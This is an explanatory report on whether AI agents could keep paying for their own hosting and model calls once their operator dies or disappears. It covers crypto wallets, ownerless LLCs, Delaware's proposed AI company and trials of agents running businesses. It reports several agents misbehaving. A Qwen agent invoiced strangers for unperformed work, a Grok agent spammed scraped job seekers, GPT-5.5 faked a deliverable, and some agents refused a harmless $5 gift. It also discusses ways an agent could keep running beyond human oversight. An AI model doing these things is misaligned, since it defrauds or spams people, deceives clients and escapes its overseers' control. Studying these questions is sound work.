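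An abandoned agent would do best with its own wallet, because a relative who found the operator's key to a shared one could empty it without knowing that an agent depended on the money. Cloudflare's Virtual Wallets would be closer to a shared wallet, since the agent spends from a human's account and the human sets the limit.

Qu and colleagues are probably right that central control can't rule out such agents everywhere, but this doesn't mean that any particular agent is likely to survive. Their claim would hold even if only one self-funding agent in a thousand found a tolerant host and kept running.

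### Which services still need a human?

| Service | What a person does at the start | When the agent might need a person again | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare and Stripe protocol | Logs in to Stripe, accepts terms and sets up billing | The card fails, or the agent needs a higher limit | Open beta |
| Temporary Cloudflare account | Nothing | Within 60 minutes, to claim the account | Live since June 2026 |
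| x402 purchase | Nothing, if the agent already has a funded wallet | The wallet runs out of money | Live on AWS's CloudFront; closed beta on Cloudflare |
| Cloudflare Wallets | Opens a Cloudflare account and funds the wallet | The agent reaches its limit | Only handles, as of August 2026 |
| Cloudflare bill paid in USDC | Connects a wallet and signs a permit | The wallet runs out, or Cloudflare suspends the account | Offered at checkout |
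| Conway Cloud | A creator sets up the agent | The credits run out | In use by at least one agent |

Only x402 lets an agent make an ordinary purchase without a human. The seller doesn't need to know who is paying, and the agent can keep buying in the same way. Temporary accounts also work without a human, but only for an hour. With Stripe's protocol and Cloudflare's USDC billing, a person does the initial setup, and the agent can then continue for as long as the payment method lasts. Cloudflare's planned wallets would keep a person involved for longer, because someone has to adjust the limits.

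An operator who expected to disappear could combine some of these by running the example agent's program on Cloudflare, paying that bill from a wallet, and having the agent buy its model calls through x402. With $3,840 of USDC, the agent could run for a year without a card, a bank or prepaid credits. But if someone complained about the agent, Cloudflare would still write to the operator, who might no longer be there to answer.

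## Can an account lawfully continue after its owner dies or disappears?

A wallet may pay a hosting bill for years, but the customer is still the person or company that agreed to the host's terms. If that person dies, the account becomes a matter for their estate. If they only forgot about the agent, they still owe whatever it spends. An operator could make a company the customer instead, and one law professor argues that such a company could keep operating with software in charge and no human owner. No court is known to have accepted this.

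### Who is the customer?

US law generally treats a software agent as a tool. *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014) quotes an influential summary of American agency law that describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". If the example agent rents a second server, the law would generally treat its operator as the renter.

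The AI agent on Air Canada's website told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after booking. The airline refused to pay, arguing that it wasn't responsible for what the agent had told him. According to *Principals* (D'Souza, 2026), a Canadian tribunal took this to mean that the airline saw its agent as legally separate and responsible for itself. The tribunal called the argument remarkable and made the airline pay.

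Anthropic's commercial terms and AWS's customer agreement both require the provider's consent before a customer transfers the contract to someone else. A relative who finds the operator's password can log in, but doesn't become the customer by doing so.

### Death, forgetfulness and dissolution

When an operator dies, an executor or other legal representative usually takes control of the estate and pays the operator's debts from it, including any the agent had already incurred. The representative can ask the host to close the account, and the bank will normally freeze the operator's own account once it learns of the death. Until somebody tells them, the bank and the host may keep both accounts open.

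A representative who wanted to keep the agent running would need the providers' consent to take over the accounts and would have to justify the expense to creditors and heirs. The example agent costs nearly $3,900 a year, an expense that is hard to defend unless the agent earns money or does something the estate needs.

An operator who is alive but has forgotten the agent remains bound by every contract. Over two years, the example agent would cost them about $7,800, and they might also have to pay for any harm it did. Bayern thinks courts could hold a designer negligent for launching an unreasonably dangerous system, and could also hold people liable for keeping a physically dangerous one running. Qu and colleagues point out that the threat of liability deters people only if there is an identifiable owner who remains accountable. A forgotten agent on ordinary accounts has such an owner,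 because the card and the contract identify the operator.

A dissolved company continues to exist while it winds up, which means collecting what it owns, paying its debts and closing its business. Bayern (2019), in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?*, notes that this can take years, during which the company can still sue and be sued. Its hosting contract could therefore continue for a while, and an agent might lawfully help with the winding-up. Once the company ceases to exist, the host no longer has a customer, even if its old payment card still works.

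### Bayern's company without owners

The simplest way to prepare for an operator's death is to put the accounts in the name of a company with two owners. If one dies, the other can keep the company going, answer its email and show their own passport.

Shawn Bayern's idea removes the second owner too. It uses the limited liability company (LLC), a common American business form whose owners are called members. An operating agreement between them sets how the company is run, and the law leaves them a great deal of freedom over what to put in it. Bayern's method has four steps:

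1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder adopts an operating agreement under which the company does what a piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the company any equipment and intellectual property that the software needs.
4. The founder leaves, and the company has no members.

The company could then hold contracts and property in its own name. If the company owned the example agent's accounts, the founder's later death would not affect them.

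The fourth step is difficult because more than twenty states base their LLC laws on a uniform act under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Allowing a period without members has an ordinary purpose. In one of Bayern's examples, the last parent in a family company dies, and the children have 30 days to decide whether to take over.

Bayern argues that the 90-day limit is only a default. The uniform act lists the rules that an operating agreement can't change, and this limit isn't among them, so a founder could extend the period indefinitely. New York's law sets 180 days "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides. Virginia's law has no default limit.

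If a state did require members, the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then leave both. Each company would formally have a member, but no human would be in charge of either. Only one state would need to allow this, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal affairs.

### Would a court accept it?

Bayern's main critic is Matthew Scherer, who sets out his case in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018). According to Bayern, Scherer argues courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left. New York defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", and other states' laws seem to be written for companies run by either members or managers. Scherer also thinks courts would reject the result as absurd, even if a literal reading of the law allowed it.

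Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that another section of the same law expressly allows a period without members. In the uniform act, "member-managed" just means "not manager-managed", so the term doesn't prove that there must be a member.

Bayern's answer to the charge of absurdity is more practical. In *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019), he imagines a homeowner who sells her house to an LLC run by a robot. The company doesn't have to show her its operating agreement, so the question may not come up until long after the sale. By then it would be odd to return the house to her and let her keep the money because she disliked the buyer.

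Bayern argues convincingly that an LLC can have no members for a time, but it's less clear that a court would let a founder make that gap permanent. The laws he cites mostly deal with companies waiting for an owner, such as the family company or a "shelf" company registered for later use. Bayern accepts that a shelf company differs from one run by software.

The argument about the house is also weaker for a hosting account. A homeowner would have to go to court to undo a sale, but a host that didn't like its customer could suspend the account and leave the company to sue.

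LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, accepts that Bayern's method works and considers this a serious danger. He expects software-controlled companies to be most successful at crime, because they are hard to catch and impossible to punish, and because the company's identity conceals the software. He also argues that governments, particularly in the US, can't tell who controls the companies they register.

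Registration wouldn't show that a state had approved the method, because the founder files papers for an ordinary company with one member and leaves later. Vermont allows an LLC to use blockchain technology for some or all of its governance, and in Cambridge University Press's *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern* (2021), Bayern describes new laws in Vermont and Wyoming as almost safe harbours for his techniques. But permission to govern a company through software isn't the same as permission to have no members. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against AI personhood, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*.

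Even winning in court wouldn't get the company through an identity check, because OpenAI and Anthropic want a person with authority to act for the business, and it would have no owner to send. Bayern suggests the founder could put a lawyer on retainer from the start to deal with lawsuits. The company might similarly pay somebody to answer its providers and show a passport. Paying that person $50 a month would add about 16% to the example agent's costs, and the agent would depend on an employee instead of an owner.

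### Delaware's proposed AI company

Delaware is considering a bill that would explicitly let an AI agent manage a company. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC, which could own property and make contracts. An AIC would still need exactly one owner, called a member, which could be a person or another company.

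A person's membership would end automatically at death, and an AIC with no member would dissolve. The operating agreement couldn't change this, so Bayern's fourth step would fail. One AIC also couldn't be the member of another, so two AICs couldn't own each other.

The state would at first allow AICs only in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised trial lasting 30 months. Only companies and other organisations could apply, so an AIC's member could not be an individual. If the human behind a member company died, the AIC could continue for as long as the company remained a valid member. But the company would also have to provide contact details for a living representative and report any change within five days.

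The member would also have to keep a minimum amount of money in the AIC. Suppose the state set the minimum at $5,000 and the example agent's AIC started with $6,000. If the AIC earned nothing, its balance would fall below the minimum after just over three months, although its starting cash would cover more than 18 months of expenses. The member would then have to add money. If nobody did, a creditor or the state could ask a court to dissolve the company.

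Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, write that an AIC could sue at its agent's direction. But under the June draft, only the member could sue to enforce the company's rights, so an agent whose host had wrongly closed its account couldn't sue the host by itself.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that a legal form would give injured people a specific company to sue, and that a ban would push such businesses offshore. Both have an interest in the plan. Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State and would chair the committee that admits companies to the trial. Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading work with industry on the framework.

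According to Government Technology, Patibanda-Sanchez has also said that an AI agent probably couldn't start an ordinary LLC in Delaware because of the "human touches" in the state's corporate policies. Bayern's method avoids that problem because a human starts the company.

The proposal was still a draft on November 19, 2026, and nobody had introduced it in the state legislature, according to Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. In October, the chairman of the House Oversight Committee asked Delaware's governor for documents about the proposal, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

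### Who pays if the agent causes harm?

Qu and colleagues discuss giving a self-sovereign agent limited legal personality, meaning legal status for particular purposes. People could sue the agent, and a court could fine it or order it to stop. The law could also require it to carry insurance or post a bond. The agent wouldn't gain human-like rights. The practical purpose is to give people a defendant that can pay damages.

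Qu and colleagues worry that full personhood would shield the people who release agents. Suppose an agent with $500 in its wallet causes $20,000 of damage. If the agent alone is liable, the victim gets at most $500, and the person who released it keeps any profits they have already taken out. Qu and colleagues would let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, but would also keep some liability for those who materially enabled or benefited from its release, especially if they left out required safeguards.

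Delaware's draft would protect the member more than this. A member who had kept the AIC properly funded generally wouldn't owe its debts, even if an honest accident cost more than the company had. The protection wouldn't cover fraud, wilful violations of law, or business that the member knew or should have known was outside the company's stated purpose. Bayern points out that an ordinary LLC doesn't protect people from liability for their own wrongs, so a careless designer could probably still be sued.

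### Rules on knowing who is behind an account

In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identities of their foreign customers. The companies would have had to collect details such as each customer's name, address, source of payment, email address and phone number. They would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

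The department had not finalized the proposal by January 2025, when President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders it was based on. The other, a 2021 order on cyberattacks, stayed in force. The main checks would not have applied to an American operator's agent in any case, though the host would first have had to establish that the customer wasn't foreign.

Banks already have such duties. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) explains that software can't simply appear as a counterparty in traditional finance, because it would have to go through account opening, know-your-customer checks and decisions about who is liable. "Know Your Agent" proposals would similarly tie each agent to a responsible person or organisation. In Gong's framework, an agent may carry out the transaction, but its legal principal remains a human or an institution. Others need to know who authorised the agent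 and what limits they set.

A record like this could correctly name a principal who had died. It would help a victim find the estate, but it wouldn't stop the agent unless somebody checked that the principal was still alive and reachable. If the principal had to renew the record in person every year, an abandoned agent could keep its credentials for a year at most, and for about six months on average if principals were equally likely to disappear at any point between renewals.

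## Have agents earned enough to cover their own costs?

Once the operator has gone, an agent has to earn more before the money held for it by a company or in a wallet runs out. The example agent would need revenue of $320 every 30 days to break even. In trials with real customers, agents that had to find the customers themselves earned little or nothing. Agents have done better in shops and businesses that people set up for them, but the published results tend to leave out the cost of the model calls or the human help.

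### A day in charge of a live app

In July 2026, Bottleneck Labs, which tests agents on real business tasks, put an agent called Saul in charge of a working business for 24 hours. According to the lab's *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, Saul ran on OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol and had instructions to grow the business as much as possible.

Bottleneck Labs supplied almost everything an operator would need to provide. Saul had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address, a bank account with $250, a virtual card with another $100, and unlimited model calls. The business was GutCheck, an iPhone app already on the App Store with 61 users.

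Saul made several sound changes to the app's code but spent most of the day looking for users. It couldn't post on Reddit or Product Hunt, and login errors kept it from advertising through Apple or Meta. The founder of an irritable bowel syndrome support group gave it permission to promote the app on the group's forum, but a Cloudflare bot check blocked it. The founder then posted the message himself at Saul's request.

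In the last 12 hours, Saul changed the app's price six times and finally made it free. Saul also sent a lot of unwanted email to people who had tested earlier versions.

Saul's only purchase was a $99.50 campaign on TestFi, a service that recruits people to try out apps. Saul offered the 50 testers an incentive to pay for GutCheck, so any revenue from them would have come partly out of its own budget. It also had trouble paying TestFi, because a fault at the bank hid one card's security code and its login session for the other card expired. It then tried a bank transfer, but it had only the bank's API keys and lacked the login details it needed. The payment evidently went through eventually, because the balance fell from $350 to $250.50.

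After 24 hours, GutCheck had 66 users and no new revenue.

The headline loss is $447, but the balance fell by only $99.50. The other $347.50 is most likely the cost of the model calls, which Bottleneck Labs included in its losses in a later trial. Saul sent the model 320.7 million tokens, so the calls would have cost about $1.08 per million, a plausible average for an agent that keeps resending the same history at a discounted rate.

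If so, one day of Saul's model calls cost more than the example agent's monthly bill. A $600 credit balance would have lasted Saul less than two days.

### Ten models that had to start a business

Bottleneck Labs ran a larger trial soon afterwards and described it in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). Seven models each received $300, a Mac mini and 72 hours to make as much money as possible, but none made any.

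The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. It then used Stripe to invoice strangers for more than $12,000 of work it hadn't done. Another agent, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from Hacker News and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices immediately and shut down the email accounts.

The seven agents spent about $2,800 on model calls and $360 on purchases. Model calls made up almost 90% of the cost, at about $133 per agent per day, even though most of the agents chose to sleep for most of the trial. One slept for more than 40 hours in a row.

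Andon Labs, a research group that tests agents by having them run businesses, published a similar trial on December 5, 2026, with newer models and stricter rules. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business and no human help allowed. Every business had a US bank account, a debit card, Stripe payments, web hosting and email. The agents could not contact strangers to make sales, and they had to offer something a customer couldn't get just by asking a chatbot.

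All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business, so an agent that spent nothing would have done better. It made no sales and spent only $65 per business on advertising.

The $89 may not include model calls, because advertising leaves only $24 of it for everything else, and the example agent's model calls alone would cost $32 over 77 hours. Astra also refused to accept websites' terms of service, which would make it hard for an agent to open new accounts once its operator was gone.

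These trials lasted only three days, and many companies that later do well lose money in their first week, so the results are weak evidence of what an agent could earn in a year. But the trials do resemble the situation of an abandoned agent with a small balance, which has to find its first customers within days or weeks.

### Shops with human helpers

Agents have done better when they already had customers. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs put an agent called Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic wanted to see whether results from a simulated vending business would carry over to a physical one. The shop lost money at first, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost.

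Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, newer models and better tools largely eliminated the weeks with a negative profit margin, and the business expanded to New York and London. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and collect a customer's money before ordering. One of the most useful changes was requiring it to check prices and delivery times before giving a quote.

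Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash. The number of discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash tripled the number of refunds and approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused. Cash's arithmetic was also unreliable. In one message it gave the gap between its $15,000 revenue target and the $2,649.20 earned so far as $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The two agents sometimes spent all night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", which an agent with prepaid credits would have had to pay for.

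People did much of the work. Andon Labs stocked the shelves, and a human had to approve Claudius's purchases because it had no access to a payment page. Employees also stopped it from signing an illegal contract for onions and from hiring a security guard for less than the minimum wage. Anthropic supplied the model, the premises and many curious customers, and it doesn't say what the model calls or the staff time cost. The shop shows that an agent can buy goods and resell them at a margin, but not that the margin would cover the cost of running the agent.

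Andon Labs came a little closer to counting the full cost with its other machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and similar firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and could pay Andon Labs to help with ordering and restocking. An abandoned agent could hire help the same way if the helper would take instructions from it.

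Simulated shops produce much larger profits. In Vending-Bench 2, also from Andon Labs, a model runs an imaginary vending business for a year and must handle dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. The score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000, and reports that even the best models make only a small fraction of this.

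A tenth of $63,000 is $6,300, well above the nearly $3,900 a year that the example agent costs. But the money is imaginary, and the test gives every model a working business to run. In the real trials, finding customers was the hardest part.

### Buying a business instead of starting one

Skyfall AI bought three businesses that already had customers and put its agent, Steve-001, in charge of them. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in November 2026 that monthly revenue at one of the businesses had grown by 127.7%, while monthly revenue at another was still 3% below its level when Skyfall bought it.

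This is the best evidence so far that an agent can increase a real business's income, but the percentages don't show whether Steve-001 covers its costs. A business that grew by 127.7% from $100 a month would bring in $228, which is less than the example agent needs, even before the business pays for its goods. If it had started at $10,000 a month, the extra revenue could pay for dozens of such agents. Skyfall also has an interest in making its own product look good.

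An operator could prepare for their absence in the same way, by leaving the agent a small business with regular customers. The business would have its own accounts to keep open, and the operator would need the money to buy it.

### What small public logs add

Some agents publish their own figures. These are weaker evidence than the trials because nobody checks them, but a few cover much longer periods.

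The agent samiopenlife, which lost most of its publishing accounts, reports spending about $2,370 in 79 days on a budget of $30 a day. Its only income, $50 for building a bot for a client in its second week, covered about 2% of its costs. If it had cost as little to run as the example agent, it would have spent about $843, and the $50 would have covered 6%.

*781 Cycles. $0 Revenue* describes 14 agents that ran a company through 781 rounds of work without human involvement in daily decisions. They released more than 13 products but had no users and earned no revenue. The agents could evidently build products, but nobody wanted the products or knew they existed.

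Running Unattended's *A business with nobody at the desk* is the log of an agent called Tally, which has 60 days to earn $10,000. A human set up its accounts and gave it a $100 prepaid card. Tally sells a $39 guide to running an agent like itself. Nine sales a month would cover the example agent's costs, but Tally had made none by the end of its second day. Two days is too short to judge the plan, but Tally found another AI-run business selling similar kits that still reported no revenue after about 200 days.

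Tally's log also shows that an agent's budget can leave out its main expense. After two days of writing articles, answering posts and updating its guide, Tally had spent $0 of its $100. Somebody else was presumably paying for the model calls.

Claims of large earnings need the same kind of check. A podcast credited an OpenClaw agent with making $8,000 a month, but ClawBeat's *An OpenClaw Agent ‘Made $8K/mo.’ A Human Closed All 17 Clients* (2026) reports that the agent's part was to find possible customers and send out 350 postcards. This cost about $20 in tokens and $400 in postage. A human salesperson then signed up all 17 clients, and an existing marketing agency did the work they were paying for. (ClawBeat's report is itself an AI-generated summary of an article on Medium.)

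The agent never had the $8,000 to spend, but it may still have been good value for the agency. If the operator disappeared, the agency might even take over the bills to keep the postcards going.

| Trial or log | Who supplied the accounts | Who paid for model calls | What the agent sold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, July 2026 | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs | An existing iPhone app | Lost $447 |
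| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | Bottleneck Labs | Bottleneck Labs | Whatever the agents chose | Lost about $3,160 in total |
| Andon Labs, 15 businesses | Andon Labs | Apparently Andon Labs | New products and services | All 15 lost money |
| Project Vend, second phase | Anthropic and Andon Labs | Anthropic | Snacks, drinks and custom goods | Mostly profitable weeks, with no figure for model calls or staff time |
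| Steve-001 | Skyfall AI | Apparently Skyfall AI | The products of three existing businesses | Higher revenue at one, slightly lower at another |
| samiopenlife | Unnamed | Unnamed backer, $30 a day | One bot | Lost about $2,320 |
| Running Unattended | The human owner | Apparently the owner | A $39 guide | No revenue after two days |

### Could an agent live on freelance work?

Freelance work looks like a simpler way to earn $320 a month, because clients post the jobs. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs launched in October 2025, measures how much of this work agents can do. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes 240 projects from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for individual jobs. The work includes architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web apps. Half of the projects cost $200 or less, but a few expensive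 ones raised the average to $632.60.

The agent gets the client's written brief and files, then produces the finished work. Three human reviewers compare it with what the original freelancer delivered. The agent passes if at least two of them decide that a reasonable client would accept its work as meeting the brief at least as well as the freelancer's.

When the benchmark launched, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which still led the published ranking in July 2026. Anthropic has released two newer versions of Fable since then, so the best available model can probably do better.

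The index also caps what an agent may spend on each project, which allows a rough break-even test. If clients pay what they paid the human freelancers, and an agent is equally likely to succeed on cheap and expensive projects, its expected revenue per attempt is its success rate multiplied by $632.60.

| Model | Success rate | Expected revenue per attempt | Spending cap per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
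| Manus, the best agent at launch | 2.5% | $16 | $30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $40 | $50 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $53 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $100 | $150 |

The second assumption is more realistic than it sounds, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates did not fall on projects that had taken humans longer. Actual costs should also be lower than the caps, because the testers set the caps high enough for most projects to finish. Fable 5 would break even if its attempts cost less than $100 on average.

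On these figures, the example agent could come close to supporting itself. Its $300 a month would pay for six attempts with Opus 4.8, and the expected revenue would be $316, against costs of $320. But the income would be very uneven. With an 8.33% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of earning nothing in a month is

$$(1 - 0.0833)^6 \approx 0.59.$$

The agent would have no income in three months out of five, so it would need a large reserve to cover its costs until its first success.

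The agent would also have to find six clients a month, and at that success rate only one client in 12 would accept its work. The others would want refunds or leave bad reviews, and new clients would soon stop hiring it.

The agent would find it hard to avoid this by checking its work and submitting only the good projects. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge from a leading model, and the judge passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, while human reviewers passed 8.33%. Even if the judge approved every project that the humans accepted, more than half of the projects it passed would be unacceptable. In one case, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and the only way to notice was to open the 3D model that the picture should have come from.

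The index also leaves out some of the hardest parts of freelancing. It excludes projects that require direct contact with the client, and it doesn't test whether an agent can win the job or collect payment. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) conclude that progress on such tests should correlate with real usefulness, but that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that AI could do a whole job.

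### Demand for the work agents can do

Clients can use AI themselves, so they no longer need to hire anyone for some of the work that agents do best. *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, reports that Upwork acknowledged in early 2026 that AI was affecting contracts worth $500 or less. More than half of the projects in the Remote Labor Index fall into that range.

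The data company Vollna counted fewer posted projects in 11 of Upwork's 12 main categories in 2025, with drops of 32% in writing and 20% in translation. In the first half of 2026, the number of entry-level projects fell by another 29.3%. The number of contracts involving generative AI rose by 90% in a year, but the average income from each fell by 13%.

Siddiq and Zhang, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, found a smaller fall in demand. They followed 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026, and demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026). Freelancers' education, work history and ratings also became less useful for predicting who would get hired, while their hourly rates became more useful.

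This could help an agent, which has no degree and may have no work history but can charge very little. A client who cares mainly about price might hire it. But the same change also attracts other cheap agents and people who use AI to work faster.

### Selling services to other agents

An agent could instead sell to other programs through protocols such as x402. It wouldn't have to persuade a human client or get past a bot check. So far this market is tiny. AgentMarketIndex's *Where AI agent services actually make money* lists 214,572 services and has usage figures for 97,660 of them. In the 30 days to December 5, 2026, those 97,660 received 3.33 million calls, worth $87,487 at list price.

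The $87,487 in sales averages about 90 cents per service. The example agent would need to sell 357 times that average to cover its $320 in costs. The full $87,487 would cover the costs of 273 such agents.

The true income is uncertain because AgentMarketIndex multiplies the number of calls by the advertised price instead of counting the money sellers receive. Some calls may be tests or free samples. Averages also hide the most successful sellers, and a few services may well earn more than $320 a month.

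Weekly payments in this market fell from 585,704 to 414,449 between the snapshots of November 27 and December 5, while the 30-day value at list price rose from $60,342 to $87,487. Most of the payments went through one service, X Pay, whose share fell from 81.2% to 59.6%. Without X Pay, weekly payments rose from about 110,000 to about 167,000. The rest of the market therefore seems to be growing quickly, but each payment may be worth only a few cents.

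At the average advertised price of about 3.4 cents a call, the example agent would have to sell roughly 9,500 calls a month to cover its costs, but the average service gets only 34 calls a month.

A cheaper approach would be to write an ordinary program that answers requests without using a model. The agent could then stay idle most of the time, and the service's income would only have to cover the $20 server. That would take about 600 calls to the service a month, still 17 times the average but much more realistic than 9,500. The agent would have to save some money for occasional model calls to fix the program when it broke.

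### Is one profitable niche enough?

Qu and colleagues accept that an agent may cost more to run than it earns for now, and that this helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet. They still expect one narrow line of work to be enough to cover an agent's costs, especially as those costs fall.

An agent could plausibly cover its costs by specialising in a narrow niche. In the Scale Labs results, early successes on the Remote Labor Index were concentrated in a few kinds of work, such as sound effects, logos, adverts, report writing and data retrieval. An agent that took only those jobs could have a much higher success rate than the overall score. At the median price of $200, it would need only two accepted projects a month.

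Qu and colleagues also mention an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. At that rate it would make about $857 in 30 days, far more than the example agent needs. The $200 figure comes from its creator's LinkedIn post, and one good week doesn't show that the income lasted. Samiopenlife also wrote blog posts but earned nothing from them.

A profitable niche can also disappear because it attracts competitors. Qu and colleagues expect agents to push down pay for standardised digital work, since they can run all day and copy themselves cheaply. Lower pay would hurt the agents as well as human freelancers. An agent without an operator would have to stay ahead of competitors, some of which would have human operators to open accounts and talk to clients.

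### How better models change the sums

Costs are falling. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 63 runs of programming tasks for Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites. Claude Fable 5 solved 57 runs for $146, and its successor, Fable 5.1, solved 58 for $75, so the cost per solved run fell from about $2.56 to $1.29.

Switching to a small model can save much more. *The Agentic Analytics Benchmark* (Brown, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 answered 201 questions about a company's data for $52 and got 76.6% right. DeepSeek V4 Flash cost $1 and scored 11 percentage points lower. If a customer can tolerate the extra mistakes, the cheaper model is the better choice.

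Qu and colleagues cite the model MiniMax M2.5, which costs about one dollar an hour to run, as an example of how cheap agents have become. But an agent running continuously at that price would spend about $720 in 30 days, more than twice the example agent's budget.

If the example agent's model calls became 52 times cheaper, they would cost less than $6 a month, and its total monthly bill would fall from $320 to about $26, most of it for the server. Samiopenlife earned $50 in 79 days, or about $19 a month, so even that agent's income wouldn't cover the reduced bill.

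Better models also raise revenue, by making it more likely that a client accepts the work. Let $p$ be the chance of acceptance, $V$ the price of the job and $c$ the cost of the model calls for one attempt. Leaving the server aside, the agent breaks even when

$$pV \geq c.$$

If an attempt costs $50 and the job pays $200, the agent needs to succeed 25% of the time to break even. If the cost halves, it needs to succeed only 12.5% of the time, but if the pay halves too, it needs 25% again.

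The price is likely to fall, because the client can use the same model. If the client's chance of success is also $p$, they will need $1/p$ attempts on average to get an acceptable result, at a total cost of $c/p$. They will pay the agent more than that only to save themselves the trouble of running the model and checking its work. If avoiding the trouble is worth $h$ dollars to them, then

$$V \leq \frac{c}{p} + h, \qquad \text{so} \qquad pV - c \leq ph.$$

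The agent's average profit per attempt can't be more than $ph$, however cheap the model becomes. It can earn a larger margin only if it does something the client couldn't do with the same model, perhaps because it has better tools or useful data.

This can still cover an agent's costs. Suppose each attempt costs $10 and succeeds half the time, so a success costs $20 on average. If clients will pay $5 more than that to avoid the trouble, the agent can charge up to $25. Its $300 of model calls would cover 30 attempts and produce 15 sales, worth $375. After paying $20 for the server, it would make a profit of $55 a month.

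But this agent needs a steady supply of clients, and the trials suggest that finding them is harder than doing the work. Saul could improve an app but couldn't post about it on Reddit. Future models may be more persuasive and choose products better, but websites that block bots will still block them, and rival agents will also improve.

Falling costs may therefore help an agent without an operator more by making its savings last longer than by making it profitable. If the example agent switched to a model that made its calls 52 times cheaper, a $600 balance would outlast the one-year expiry limit instead of running out after 60 days, provided somebody had left enough money for the server.

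## Could an agent live on gifts, tokens, trading or crime?

An agent that can't sell its work might get money from gifts, a cryptocurrency that rises in value, trading or crime. The best-known success is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that received bitcoin and tokens later valued at millions of dollars, though a human controlled its wallet. Agents that emailed strangers in 2026 to ask for $20 seem to have raised nothing.

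### Would an agent spend a gift?

A gift helps only if the agent will accept it and can complete a payment. *AI Agents Decline Free Beer but Have a Big Heart*, by Cesarano, Andersson and colleagues, tested this by offering eleven agents a prepaid card with $5 of real money. "Free beer" is programmers' slang for something given at no cost. The paper was written for SIGBOVIK, a computer science conference for humorous papers.

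The agents were different combinations of model and software, including programming tools and chatbots that can control a web browser. The researchers sent each one the same message, changing only the agent's name. They thanked it for its work, gave it the card and billing details, and told it to spend the money on anything it liked online, without mentioning charity. Ten agents were supposed to finish alone, and the researchers were ready to help the eleventh if it asked.

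Seven agents refused and one stalled. The three payments that went through were all donations. ChatGPT's browser agent gave $5 to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, after asking the researchers to approve the final click. In a second trial, with no stored information about its user, it chose Doctors Without Borders. The third agent picked the Wikimedia Foundation but asked the researchers to complete the checkout, which took 15 minutes and about $10 worth of a researcher's time.

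None of the agents bought anything for itself. The $5 would have paid for half a day of the example agent's model calls, but these agents had no bills of their own because they ran on somebody else's account. Some also thought they were looking at fraud. One concluded that the card was stolen, and another advised the researchers to freeze it. An agent with its own wallet and instructions to keep itself funded might well behave differently.

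One refusal by the Claude browser extension would matter more to an abandoned agent, because the extension cited a rule against typing card numbers into websites, even with permission. An agent following that rule couldn't use a donated card to buy model credits. Even the willing agents had trouble with payment pages. In one trial, a cookie notice hid the card fields, and the agent had to zoom out to find the button that closed it.

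### Agents that email strangers for money

On the platform iLands, a person creates an agent that looks for paid work online. Each action costs the agent tokens, which on iLands are a unit of credit worth about a tenth of a cent, and the agent's earnings can pay for more.

In September 2026 these agents began to attract attention by emailing journalists and academics. Tangermann (2026) reported in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* that the news site Futurism had received more than a dozen such emails in six weeks. One came from an agent called Yun, whose profile picture appeared to show a child. Yun described looking for work as "a survival mechanic for me". It wrote that it had spent two weeks trying to earn its first $20 from outside the platform, and that its service listing had received no orders in 26 days.

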